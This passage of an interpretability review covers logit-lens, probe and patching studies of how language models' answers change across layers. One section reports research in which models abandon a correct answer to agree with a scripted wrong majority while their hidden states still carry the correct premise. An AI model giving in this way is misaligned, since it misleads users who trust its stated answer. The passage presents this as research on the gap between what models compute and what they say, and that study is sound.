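In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), the best-known study of reversed leads, Halawi and colleagues gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task before each test item. In some prompts all the labels were wrong in a consistent way, for instance with every positive review labelled "Negative" and every negative one "Positive". The researchers used the logit lens to read the models' predictions at each layer.

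In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples. It diverged at what the researchers call a critical layer, which in GPT-J fell between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones. Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 of 28 raised its average accuracy with false examples from 37% to 48%, while its accuracy with correct examples fell only from 66% to 64%. The gains were smaller in other models, about three points in GPT2-XL and one in GPT-NeoX.

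Zeroing only the late attention heads in GPT-J worked as well as zeroing the whole late layers, while zeroing only the late multilayer perceptrons changed almost nothing. The researchers then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the test item, and picked the five strongest on a toy dataset. Removing these five heads closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between correct and false examples across 14 other datasets. On the toy dataset, the heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's, compared with an average of about zero for random sets of five heads.

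This is good evidence that late heads copy false labels from the examples. Halawi and colleagues go further and conjecture that the model "knows" the right answer but outputs the wrong one. In one control, they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", which are unrelated to film reviews. Early layers then did no better than chance, although accuracy still fell in the later ones. The early lead for the true label therefore depended on the meaning of the label words. That fits a model that works out the sentiment before it infers the rule from the examples, but it also fits a simple association between praise and the word "positive".

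Removing heads also has limits. It left more than 60% of the gap, and, as the researchers acknowledge, setting a head's output to zero can put the model in a state it never normally reaches. The models date from 2019 to 2023. Continuing this line of work, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) found in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* that a single example with a corrupted rule can substantially reduce performance.

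Calling this "overthinking" also assumes that the true label is the right output. If 40 examples consistently swap two labels, a reasonable reader might conclude that the task is to swap them. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) develops this view with a task in which the early answer is a step towards the final one. Its prompts contain sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". A model that has inferred the rule answers 7, the ordinary sum plus one.

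With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B followed the rule 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues identified six attention heads that add the extra one and replaced their outputs with those from a run on ordinary addition. The model then gave the ordinary sum in every case. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The same heads also affect answers on MMLU when the examples shift each answer by one letter, so that "A" becomes "B". Replacing their outputs restored many of the unshifted letters, but not all.

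If such examples precede the Canberra prompt, the model should output "C". "B" might lead in the middle layers and then lose to "C", even though the model never changed which city it identified as Australia's capital. "B" would be an intermediate result that later layers depend on, so the model would have considered it in the fullest sense. The experiment shows only that the model outputs the ordinary answer without the shift, and doesn't prove that this answer led in the middle layers. Still, it is a reason not to treat every late reversal as an error. Ye and colleagues warn that removing such heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities, since the heads also help with ciphers and with addition in base 8.

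### Forbidden words

Forbidding a word creates a conflict between the natural answer and the permitted one. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with a one-word answer, such as a question about the capital of France, with and without an instruction not to use that word. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word, which happened on 624 prompts.

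The comparison is clearest on the 903 prompts where the model had at least an 80% chance of giving the word when no rule forbade it. The model succeeded on 465 of them and failed on 438. Without the ban, the logit-lens curves for the two groups were nearly identical, ending at a probability of 0.93 for the successes and 0.94 for the failures. With the ban, the forbidden word's average probability in the successes peaked near layer 25 (numbered from 0 to 27) and then fell to 0.22, while in the failures it kept rising to 0.86.

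Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since a failure is a prompt on which the model answers with the forbidden word, so the two groups have to end far apart. The definitions do not determine where the curves separate, or that the forbidden word's probability should first rise on successful prompts. The curves show average probabilities, so they do not show on how many prompts the forbidden word took the lead.

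Rana also measured how much each component adds to the forbidden word's logit. In the last layer, the multilayer perceptron added 9.7 logits in successes and 12.4 in failures, while attention subtracted 1.2 and 0.8, respectively. So even in successes, the last layer overall raised the forbidden word's raw logit while the word's probability fell. The logits of other words must have risen more, which a plot of the forbidden word's lead over them would show.

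To test what the late states carry, Rana copied states at the answer position from the run without the ban into the run with it, using 250 prompts. Patching any layer up to 17 had almost no effect. In successes, the forbidden word's probability rose by at most 0.07 when the patch came after layer 24 or 25, by 0.24 after layer 26 and by 0.38 after layer 27. The last figure is expected, because replacing the final state replaces the output. But the word was still mostly suppressed after the layer 25 patch, even though the patched state came from a run with no ban, so layers 26 and 27 must have brought in much of the instruction's effect from earlier positions in the prompt.

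When the model avoids "Paris", the losing candidate is the correct answer to the question. The model was following a rule about what to write, so the reversal is no evidence that it changed its assessment of the facts. But a forbidden word can also score highly because the ban mentions it. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. On prompts where the word was unlikely to begin with, the average rise in failures was 0.41. A run without the ban measures how strongly the question alone favours the word, which makes it possible to separate that effect from the effect of the mention. The curve alone can't separate them. All of these results come from one model.

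### Answers that give in to a majority

A model can also abandon a correct answer because others disagree. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, asked whether the hidden states still carry any trace of the original answer when this happens. They used questions with an intermediate step that nobody in the conversation mentions, such as Spain when the question asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The model first answered alone. Three scripted participants then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

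Ni and Zou first tried to read the answer directly, as a multiple-choice letter, but this method failed their check. For the check, they told models to report a particular letter regardless of the model's own answer, so they knew that the stated and preferred letters differed. At the layer they had chosen in advance, the model's own letter ranked first in none of 1,000 cases. Reading the letter was therefore useless for detecting a hidden preference, so they switched to reading the intermediate step.

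They used the Jacobian lens to check whether the original intermediate step, here "Spain", was among the top 100 tokens at the position where the second answer begins. They averaged this over a set of layers fixed in advance and subtracted the same average for an unrelated control, such as another country. Except for its first column of figures, the table covers only cases where a model gave in.

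| Model | Gave in | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a note that it had submitted one. The intermediate step was still readable in all four models, so they must be able to recompute it from the question. The models also gave in on a different set of questions. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions when it could not see its earlier answer.

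These figures measure whether a token is present, not whether it leads, so "Spain" could rank 90th and still count. With a cut-off at the top 10 tokens, the figure drops to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models. Much of the contrast between the lenses also depends on the cut-off. When Ni and Zou compared ranks directly, in Qwen3.6-27B the logit lens placed the original step above the control about as often as the Jacobian lens did, and in Gemma it did so slightly more clearly.

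In one control, a coordinator ordered the models to give a particular answer. The prompt still named the Sagrada Familia, but the reading for the intermediate step fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the others. This suggests that the reading depends on more than the landmark's association with Spain. The control also means that a low reading does not prove that a model was persuaded, because a model told what to say may never work out the answer.

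The readout does pick up associations elsewhere. When models gave in to the majority, it also showed an intermediate step that would fit the majority's answer, as Italy fits Rome, with readings of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the Qwen and Gemma models. Almost all of this result came from other kinds of question, such as the country of a person's birth city, where the majority's answer fits many cities. The models could not have deduced the particular city from the country, so Ni and Zou do not claim that the models inferred the majority's reasoning.

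They added the original step's direction to the hidden state of models that had given in, to test whether the step could still affect the output. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated direction of the same kind. It had no such effect in Gemma or Llama, although adding the direction of the answer itself worked in every model. In the Qwen models, later layers can still get from "Spain" to "Madrid". But strengthening a signal does not show what it was doing at its normal strength, and removing it would be a better test.

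Ni and Zou's results support the claim that a model can compute the premise of the correct answer while it states a different answer, but they say their readout does not show what a model believes. The hidden premise is also no more reliable a guide to the truth than the stated answer. When copies of each model debated freely, the most common stated answer after the first round of discussion was at least as accurate as the most common answer read from the hidden states (76% against 71% in Qwen3.5-4B).

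If "A", for Sydney, leads until layer 18 of the Canberra prompt and then loses to "B", similar comparisons can narrow down the cause. A researcher could first delete the question and keep only the list of cities. If "A" still leads, its lead doesn't depend on being asked about capitals. If it doesn't, the researcher could remove the part of the state that favours Sydney at layer 12. A change in the final scores would show that later layers use that part. The researcher could also ask the model in several other ways whether Sydney is the capital. If it reliably answers no, there is little reason to say it ever believed that Sydney was the capital, though it may have computed a score for Sydney.

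## What a flat curve can mean

Sometimes no candidate takes the lead. Suppose the four letters of the Canberra prompt stay within 0.2 logits of each other through the first 30 layers of a 36-layer model. It is tempting to conclude that the model has no evidence about the answer, but that only follows if six premises are true:

1. The curve describes this question. If it is an average over many questions, their individual curves are flat too.
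2. The scored tokens are the ones the model would use to answer.
3. Any evidence the model has would reach the answer position.
4. It would arrive there within those 30 layers.
5. The lens would turn it into a difference between the candidates' scores.
6. The evidence would favour one candidate over all the others.

### Flat until late, or tied at the end

The last layer is the place to start, because the lens gives the model's actual logits there. If "B" jumps to a logit lead of 5 over each of the other letters at layer 34 and keeps it, "B" ends with 98% of the candidates' probability. The model then strongly prefers "B", and the flat stretch shows only that this preference did not appear in the lens scores before layer 34.

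Such late increases are fairly common. Balogh found that in GPT-2 Small, the correct token first ranked top under the tuned lens at the last layer for 3.0% of tokens. The model predicted 39.0% of tokens correctly, so this happened in about one in 13 correct predictions. Rana's curves for the forbidden word also stayed near zero through most of the network, even when the word ended with a high probability.

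If the letters are still within 0.2 logits of each other at the last layer, the output only weakly favors one of them. Each letter then has between 21% and 29% of the candidates' probability, and a small change to the prompt could change the winner. The printed answer doesn't show this, because a model that always picks the top token prints "B" whether B leads by 0.01 logits or by 10. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) asked Gemma-4-31B-it to choose between two actions, A and B, in 9,600 prompts. The two logits were exactly tied in 20 of them, which were excluded because a tie defines no choice.

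The hidden state may contain the answer even when the output is weak or wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials where a model chose the wrong one of about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer recovered the right candidate 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

### The rival explanations and how to test them

If all six premises hold, the model lacks the information. Each premise that fails gives a different explanation of the flat curve.

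Averaging can produce a flat curve even when individual questions have clear leads. If "B" is 2 logits ahead of "A" on 50 questions and 2 behind on another 50, the mean difference is zero, but the standard deviation is 2, so reporting the spread reveals the problem. Tracking each question's eventual winner before averaging, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal do, also helps, but early leads can still cancel if that winner starts ahead on half the questions and behind on the rest. *BeliefScope* (2026) found a similar effect in a Llama model's answers, which shifted considerably in opposite directions in response to evidence but changed little on average.

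A curve can also be flat because the evidence for two candidates balances. If the model has equally strong evidence for Sydney and Canberra, the scores for "A" and "B" will be close to each other but well above those for "C" and "D". A plot of the leader's margin over its strongest rival would look flat, even though the four separate scores would change across layers. Another test is to replace Sydney with an implausible city, such as Paris. Canberra should then take the lead if evidence for Sydney was offsetting the evidence for Canberra, but not if the model has no information about the capital.

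A preference for a letter can cancel evidence in the same way. Suppose the model favours "A" by 1 logit whatever the question, and its evidence favours Canberra by 1 logit. The two letters tie when Canberra is option "B", but Canberra leads by 2 logits when it is option "A". Rotating the options therefore distinguishes this case from one where the model lacks the information.

*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) shows how much evidence a model's preference for one label can hide. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B logic problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown", each correct equally often. On a test set with new vocabulary, the model's scores favoured "unknown" on 999 of 1,000 problems. They then added a fixed number to each label's score. They chose these numbers on other problems, without using the correct answers, so that the three labels would win about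 equally often. Accuracy rose from 33% to 60%. On one problem whose answer was "true", "unknown" had led by 2.4, and the correction put "true" ahead by 0.85. Because the added numbers were the same for every problem, the scores must already have varied with the right answer.

In the same study, accuracy depended heavily on which text was scored. On problems like those used to train the probe, a probe at the answer position was right 97% of the time, and the label logits were right 57% of the time. Scoring each complete answer, including its closing tag, gave 33%, which is chance. A researcher can make a similar mistake with a multiple-choice prompt by scoring "B" when the model is about to write "B" with a leading space. *Mind the Gap* compares these two tokens. Listing the top tokens of the whole vocabulary at the last layer usually reveals the error.

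The remaining explanations concern where and when the information is present. Lincroft and colleagues warn that information later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token. It may lie along directions the lens does not read, or at another position; Wong and colleagues, for example, could read the winning option before the final bracket. The model may also compute it only in the last layers. Patching helps to separate these cases. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, patching showed that the state could determine the letter before the largest rise in the letter's lens score. If patching the answer position at a flat layer changes nothing, the information is probably elsewhere or not yet computed.

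| Explanation | Test | Result that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the information | Ask without options, ask an easier version, and probe several positions | Answers are no better than guesses in any format, but the easier version works; probes that pass a control task stay at chance |
| Evidence for two candidates balances | Plot all scores; replace one strong rival with an implausible option | Two candidates lie above the rest; the other one leads after the replacement |
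| A letter preference cancels the evidence | Rotate the options | The lead appears under some letters and vanishes under others |
| The lens misses the relevant directions | Probe or patch the same state; try a Jacobian lens | The probe predicts answers to new questions, or patching changes the output, while the lens curve is flat |
| The information is at another position | Probe and patch the option newlines and later tokens | Patching another position changes the answer, but patching the answer position does not |
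| The researcher scored the wrong tokens | List the top tokens of the whole vocabulary | A different spelling, a space or an opening phrase ranks first |
| The model computes the answer in the last layers | Record every layer; patch all positions before the jump | A clear lead appears late, and probes find no answer anywhere before it |
| Averaging cancels opposite curves | Plot individual curves and their spread | Single questions have clear leads with opposite signs |

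A flat curve can have more than one cause at once. Testing the model on an easier question, such as the colour-copying task, helps to show whether the answer format is one of them.

### Counting in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) argues that models can represent a count internally but fail to output it. The main experiments gave Qwen3-8B passages that mentioned cats along with distractors such as dogs, and asked how many cats there were. The full set of 4,320 prompts used counts of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 and varied the number of distractors, the length of the passage and the spacing of the mentions.

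Garcia trained linear probes to predict a number from the average hidden state at the positions that mention the animal. The probes were ridge regressions, which penalise large weights. Their R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean, was 0.977 at layer 0, peaked at 0.997 and was 0.992 at layer 35. R² also exceeded 0.99 for probes in Pythia-410M and Mistral-7B.

For 500 of the prompts, Garcia then applied the logit lens at all 36 layers, both to this average state and to the state at the last token. A reading counted as correct if the true count scored highest among the numbers 1 to 20.

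| Readout | Highest accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Lens on the average state at the mentions | 23.4% | 21 |
| Lens at the last token | 41.6% | 26 |
| Model's output at the last token | 38.6% | 35 |

The lens reading at the mentions was only slightly better than always naming the same one of the six counts, which would be right about 17% of the time. This low score is weak evidence of a fault in the model, because the next word after a mention in the middle of a passage is not expected to be a number. Garcia also notes that the averaged state does not exist at any position in the model.

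The averaging itself may even produce part of the count. Suppose one entry of the state is 1 at the first mention, because no mention precedes it, and 0 at every later mention. Over n mentions, that entry averages 1/n, so the average determines the count even though no single state contains it.

The last token gives a fairer comparison. Garcia reports a probe R² of at least 0.99 there from layer 2 onwards, while the lens's accuracy began to rise only at layer 22. So for about 20 layers, a linear probe could recover a count that the lens could not. In a separate set with counts of 1 to 9, rounding the layer-2 probe's prediction gave the exact count on 96.0% of test prompts. Probes trained on shuffled counts had an average R² of −0.042, so the result does not come from memorising the training prompts.

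The probe itself may be completing the count. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports probes that recovered correct sums from models that answered wrongly. A probe with access to the numbers being added might learn to add them, but the paper suggests it is more plausible that its probes refined partial, noisy information about the result. An R² of 0.99 at layer 2 could likewise mean that the state contains quantities that a linear formula can combine into the count.

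The lens read smaller counts more accurately. At the last token, its accuracy reached about 73% for counts of 1 to 3 by layer 30, but never exceeded about 10% for a count of 12. Tokenization may explain part of this difference. Garcia says elsewhere in the paper that counts from 10 to 20 need two output tokens, so no single score at the last token stands for "12".

### Why the lens missed the count

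Garcia's explanation is that the model stores the count along directions nearly orthogonal to the digit rows of the unembedding. The average absolute cosine with these rows was 0.016 for the probes' directions, compared with 0.013 for random directions and 0.115 for a probe trained to predict the model's next token.

These figures may overstate the mismatch. Garcia also estimated the count direction from differences between average states and from the states' main axis of variation. Those estimates gave cosines of 0.038 and 0.040, about three times the random value, so the alignment was weak but not clearly absent.

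A tuned lens would not have solved the problem, because it imitates the final hidden state and so fails whenever that state doesn't express the count. Garcia fitted an affine map from each layer to the final hidden state and scored the result with the original digit rows. On a test with four counts, accuracy stayed at chance (25%) at every layer, while reading the intermediate states directly reached 45.8%.

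*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* gives a different explanation for counting errors, which is that later layers suppress a correct answer. Garcia's last-token curve gives little support for this explanation on these prompts, since accuracy fell only from 41.6% at layer 26 to 38.6% at the output. But the curve covers only animal counts, and the explanation comes from character counting, where errors may have a different cause.

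### The two repairs

Garcia first retrained only the nine unembedding rows for the digits 1 to 9 (36,864 parameters). For the second repair, Garcia fine-tuned 7.67 million parameters that adjust the queries and values in the attention heads. The table gives accuracy on counts of 1 to 9. "Digits only" means that the highest-scoring digit counts as the answer, even if another token scores higher.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Digits only | Any next token | Free generation |
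|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention fine-tuned | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The 60.3% comes from rows trained to outscore the other tokens as well as the wrong digits. The 83.1% is an average over a mixture of counting animals, counting characters and addition. Three runs trained only on animal counts reached 94.5% to 97.0%.

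Retraining the nine rows also raised digits-only accuracy from 49.3% to 98.0% for counting characters and from 57.7% to 99.2% for finding the length of a list. But when the repaired model wrote freely in a separate test, it produced no digit within eight tokens on any prompt. Forcing it to write digits raised accuracy to 59.2%.

The first repair is evidence that the final state contains usable information about the count. It does not show that the original model used that information, because the nine retrained rows are in effect a nine-class linear probe at the output. Fine-tuning attention is weaker evidence about the original states, since training on correct counts can teach the model to compute something new.

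Reading the wrong position probably accounts for part of the failure. On all 600 baseline prompts in the main comparison, the model's top next token was something other than a digit, such as a space or a line break, so the last prompt token was not strictly the answer position. In another test with 300 prompts, the highest-scoring digit at that position was right 11.3% of the time. When the unchanged model wrote up to eight tokens, the first number it wrote was right 38.8% of the time. On more natural passages with a chat format, the unchanged model was right 88.7% of the time. Three problems may therefore have combined: the lens read the wrong directions, it read them slightly before the answer, and the largest count had no single token.

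Option letters did not show the same mismatch. On MMLU, the cosines between Garcia's probe directions and the rows for A to D ranged from 0.31 to 0.48, and retraining those rows lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 55.6%. The counting result is therefore a poor default explanation for a flat curve for option letters.

### When a probe finds nothing either

If a probe also fails, a flat curve is more likely to mean that the information is missing. How much more likely depends on whether the probe could have detected it. Suppose a probe for one of four equally common answers is right 30% of the time in the long run, against 25% for guessing. In a test with 100 questions, it needs 33 correct answers to beat chance at the 5% level, which happens only about 29% of the time. With 1,000 questions, it would beat chance at that level about 97% of the time. The near-baseline probes on LogiQA and MathQA could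 also have missed weak signals.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, study a related problem with two classes, in which only some of the examples carry any signal. Their main application is detecting social bias, where many sentences mention no gender, race, religion or age. The smallest share of informative examples that a test can reliably detect is approximately

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

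Here n is the number of test examples, s is the distance between the classes in standard deviations, δ is the false-alarm rate and γ is the chance of missing a real signal. The z values are the corresponding points of the normal distribution. With δ = 5%, γ = 20%, s = 1 and n = 400, the threshold is about 0.25, so the test will usually find nothing if a model has evidence on only a tenth of the questions. Hai and Li recommend calling this result "underpowered", not "unbiased".

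A curve can also be flat because the probe had too little training data. Garcia's probes showed almost no trace of the answers to GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and Garcia concludes that the model does not encode those answers before it starts writing. That may be right, but even in the largest of these tests each probe had only 150 training problems, compared with 800 for counting.

A positive control checks the whole procedure by looking for something that should be there. In Sion's prompts, each action leads along a path through a small network of states. Sion tested whether probes on the hidden state before the answer could tell which of two states continued the path the model did not choose. They were right 47.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But in the positive control, the same method identified the first state on the chosen path, out of 12 candidates, only 39.9% of the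 time. Sion had required 80% in advance and therefore called the first result inconclusive.

With more data and a different layer, the control reached 88.6%. Accuracy on the unchosen path was 52.1%, with a 95% interval from 48.0% to 55.7%. This second null result makes a large effect unlikely for that probe under those conditions, but it does not rule out a small effect, a non-linear code or information at another position. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong but defeasible evidence that information is absent. The failure of a single probe is weaker evidence. When Sion reordered the rules in the prompt so that the differing rules came before the states the probe used for comparison, accuracy on the unchosen path rose to 70.3%.

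## Whether stable curves go with correct answers

A curve might predict which answer the model will give, whether that answer is true, or whether the model will keep it when asked again, but predicting one of these well is little evidence that it predicts the others. If "B" has a clear lead from layer 15 of the Canberra prompt to the last layer, that does not by itself show that the answer is more likely to be correct than if "B" had overtaken "A" only at the end.

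Suppose a model has learned from bad data that Sydney is Australia's capital. "A", the option for Sydney, could lead through every readable layer, and the model could repeat it each time someone asks. The curve would perfectly predict the answer and that the model would keep giving it, but the answer would be false. Similarly, in tests by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, Qwen3-4B's answers to SuperGPQA's hard questions were nearly fixed by layer 25 but mostly wrong.

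Whether a model keeps its answer also doesn't reliably indicate whether the answer is correct. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, followed each multiple-choice question with nine repetitions of a short prompt such as "Think again". On MathQA, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose roughly two points from about 10%, but even random switching can raise accuracy when most first answers are wrong.

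### Predicting correctness from lens features

*LLM Microscope* tests whether a model's internal states predict if its answer is right. It covers six chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. The researchers used the logit lens to compute four kinds of feature at every layer:

- the entropy of the lens distribution
- the rank of the token that the model went on to output
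- that token's cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of its probability
- its top-p presence, meaning whether it belongs to the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (0.5, 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99)

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then predicted whether the answer was right. Other random forests used the hidden state from a single layer at the first output token. The table shows results averaged over the six models. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

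| Classifier | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA AUC | MMLU accuracy | MMLU AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the more common outcome | 63% | 0.50 | 62% | 0.50 |
| Lens features from all layers | 77% | 0.81 | 73% | 0.80 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 74% | 0.68 | 74% | 0.70 |

The study's main result, about 75% accuracy from the activations at the first output token, is therefore 11 or 12 percentage points better than a constant guess. The hidden-state classifiers were nearly as accurate as the lens features but clearly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On MMLU, the models' own confidence ratings from 0 to 100 were hardly better than a constant guess.

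On TriviaQA, lens features from very early layers predicted correctness about as well as those from later ones. *LLM Microscope* takes this as evidence that information about correctness is available early. The features may instead reflect how hard the question is. An early lens rank may depend mostly on how common the output token is, and questions with obscure answers tend to be harder. A classifier could therefore use token frequency to predict correctness without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer.

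### What the curve adds to the final probability

The probability of the model's answer at the last layer is already a measure of confidence. A curve is useful for predicting errors only if it helps identify errors that this probability doesn't. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) averages tuned-lens curves separately for questions answered correctly and incorrectly. This is a sensible start, but the two groups will usually differ in final confidence too. The made-up results below illustrate the problem.

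| Final confidence | Right answers among those that settle early | Right answers among those that settle late |
|---|---|---|
| High | 360 of 400 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Low | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| All | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |

Answers that settle early are right 20 percentage points more often overall. Among answers with the same final confidence, though, accuracy does not vary with the settling layer, so the curve does not help predict correctness once the final probability is known.

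*LLM Microscope* comes closest to testing this on real models. In all six, lens features from the layers before the last gave a higher AUC than features from the last layer alone. On TriviaQA, however, the researchers found that the most important features were entropy and cross-entropy at the last layer. These results are compatible because the layer just before the last often carries much the same information as the last layer.

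The comparison also favours the earlier layers because they supply far more features. Each layer has seven features per position, so a 32-layer model has 217 from the earlier layers and seven from the last. If the model always outputs its top token, that token's rank and top-p presence never vary at the last layer, so only two of that layer's seven features are informative.

Fedzechkina and colleagues trained linear probes to recover details of an image from the logits of vision-language models answering yes-or-no questions about it. For the colour of the object in the question, with eight possibilities, the probes for Qwen3-VL-8B reached a balanced accuracy of 14% from the final "yes" and "no" logits and 62% from those two logits at every layer. With as many logits as in the every-layer test, but all from the last layer, they reached 85%. Colour is a different target from correctness, but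 the result shows that adding layers may improve a probe simply by giving it more numbers.

In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (2026), Lee and Yoshinaga asked six models whether each of 6,084 statements was true or false, and followed the logits of "True", "Yes", "Correct" and their opposites through the layers. They trained a small neural network on five subject areas to classify the statements from these curves, then tested it on a sixth. They used the model's own answers as a baseline.

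For the three most accurate models, the network was only about one percentage point more accurate than the model's own answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, accuracy rose from 90.0% to 90.7%, or roughly 43 more statements judged correctly. The gain was about four points in two 3-billion-parameter models and 23 points in Llama-3.2-1B, whose answers were close to chance. A constant preference for one of the words could account for part of that large gain. If so, adjusting the final logits might achieve the same. Lee and Yoshinaga did not train a classifier on the final logits, so their results do not show what the earlier layers add.

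The best layer for predicting correctness depends on the readout. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) used the logit lens and found that uncertainty separated right from wrong answers most clearly at the last layer. *DRIFT* (2026) used a classifier trained on hidden states and found that its AUC in Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28, then declined. A trained classifier may therefore be able to use evidence about correctness more easily before the last layers turn the hidden state into a next-token prediction.

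Even then, one good layer may be enough. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the best layer was 14 for a Llama model, 16 for a Mistral model and 18 for a Qwen model. Averaging the predictions from several layers raised AUC by at most 0.0086 over the best single layer. But averaging ignores the order of the layers, so this result doesn't rule out a signal in how the predictions change from layer to layer.

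### Classifying the path across layers

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) appended a candidate answer to each question and recorded how each layer changed the hidden state at every token. They used an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time, to predict from these changes whether the candidate was correct. They compared it with a linear probe on the middle layer's hidden state at the candidate's last token.

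In Llama-3.1-8B, they trained both classifiers on each of eight datasets in turn and tested them on other datasets. The LSTM's average accuracy on those other datasets was higher in all eight cases, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. Further tests on two training sets of school science questions, ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, help show where the gain came from.

| Classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
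|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| LSTM on changes at one layer, all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| LSTM on changes at all layers, last token | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| LSTM on changes at all layers, all tokens | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| Network that ignores the order of the changes | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| LSTM on hidden states, all layers and tokens | 83.6% | 76.6% |

The LSTM in the third row is the closest to a curve at one position. It beat the linear probe by 3 to 5 points, which is some evidence that several layers together hold a more transferable signal than one, but it is also a more flexible classifier. The last row weakens the paper's argument that changes between layers transfer better than the states themselves, since the states did at least as well on both training sets. Changes did transfer better, by 7 points, when the training set was OpenBookQA.

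Damirchi and colleagues tried simple summaries of the path, such as the size of each layer's change, the total distance travelled and the sharpness of turns. These were less reliable, and none consistently matched the accuracy the model achieved by choosing the most probable answer.

They also trained linear probes on each of the last 16 layers. The best layer was the 15th from the end for probes trained on ARC-Challenge or OpenBookQA, and the 13th from the end for ARC-Easy. Using the best layer instead of the middle one raised average accuracy by only 0.9 to 2.1 points, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the LSTM's advantage.

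The LSTM compares less favourably with the model's own performance than the paper suggests. Across all nine test datasets, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 67.9% without worked examples and 75.7% with them. The LSTM beat the first figure with six of the eight training sets and the second with only three. It also scored 96.9% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ when trained on ARC-Challenge, but 85.1% when trained on BoolQ itself. This large gap needs an explanation, and could come from a quirk of the answer format.

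These accuracies do not answer the question about final confidence either. The LSTM evaluates a candidate answer supplied by the researcher, not one the model chose. The baseline is how often the model picks the right candidate, which doesn't measure how sure it was. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) compared a path with lens features, and the path predicted correctness better (an AUC of 0.852 against 0.765). But that path runs across the steps of written reasoning, so the result is not evidence about a path through the layers of one forward pass.

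### Yes-or-no reversals on difficult images

Fedzechkina and colleagues counted reversals directly, in tuned-lens curves from three models answering questions about photographs. The number of switches between "yes" and "no" rose steadily as they added more noise or blur to the image. It also rose as the object became less salient. (GPT-5 had estimated each object's salience from a list of the image's labels, without seeing the image.)

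Reversals are therefore more common when the input is harder. The paper suggests that noise and low salience prolong "internal deliberation", but a weaker explanation would also fit. Poor evidence may produce near-ties, in which the leading answer changes easily. The final probabilities would reflect the same uncertainty, and the researchers did not test whether counting reversals improves on those probabilities.

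A default answer can also produce reversals. In a test on a separate set of computer-generated scenes, all containing the object, noise pushed the models from "yes" to "no", so accuracy fell towards zero. If "yes" leads in the middle layers by default, every final "no" requires at least one reversal. Lee and Yoshinaga saw a similar default in text models, where "True" tended to rise before "False" whether or not the statement was true. A model may therefore show a reversal when it correctly rejects "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and none when it wrongly accepts it.

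### Whether the model will keep its answer

He and colleagues also tried to predict answer changes from hidden states. They gave Gemma 3 4B questions from MathQA, recorded the hidden state at the last token after every layer, and trained linear probes to predict whether the model would change its answer on the next turn. The model changed its answer in half the examples, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

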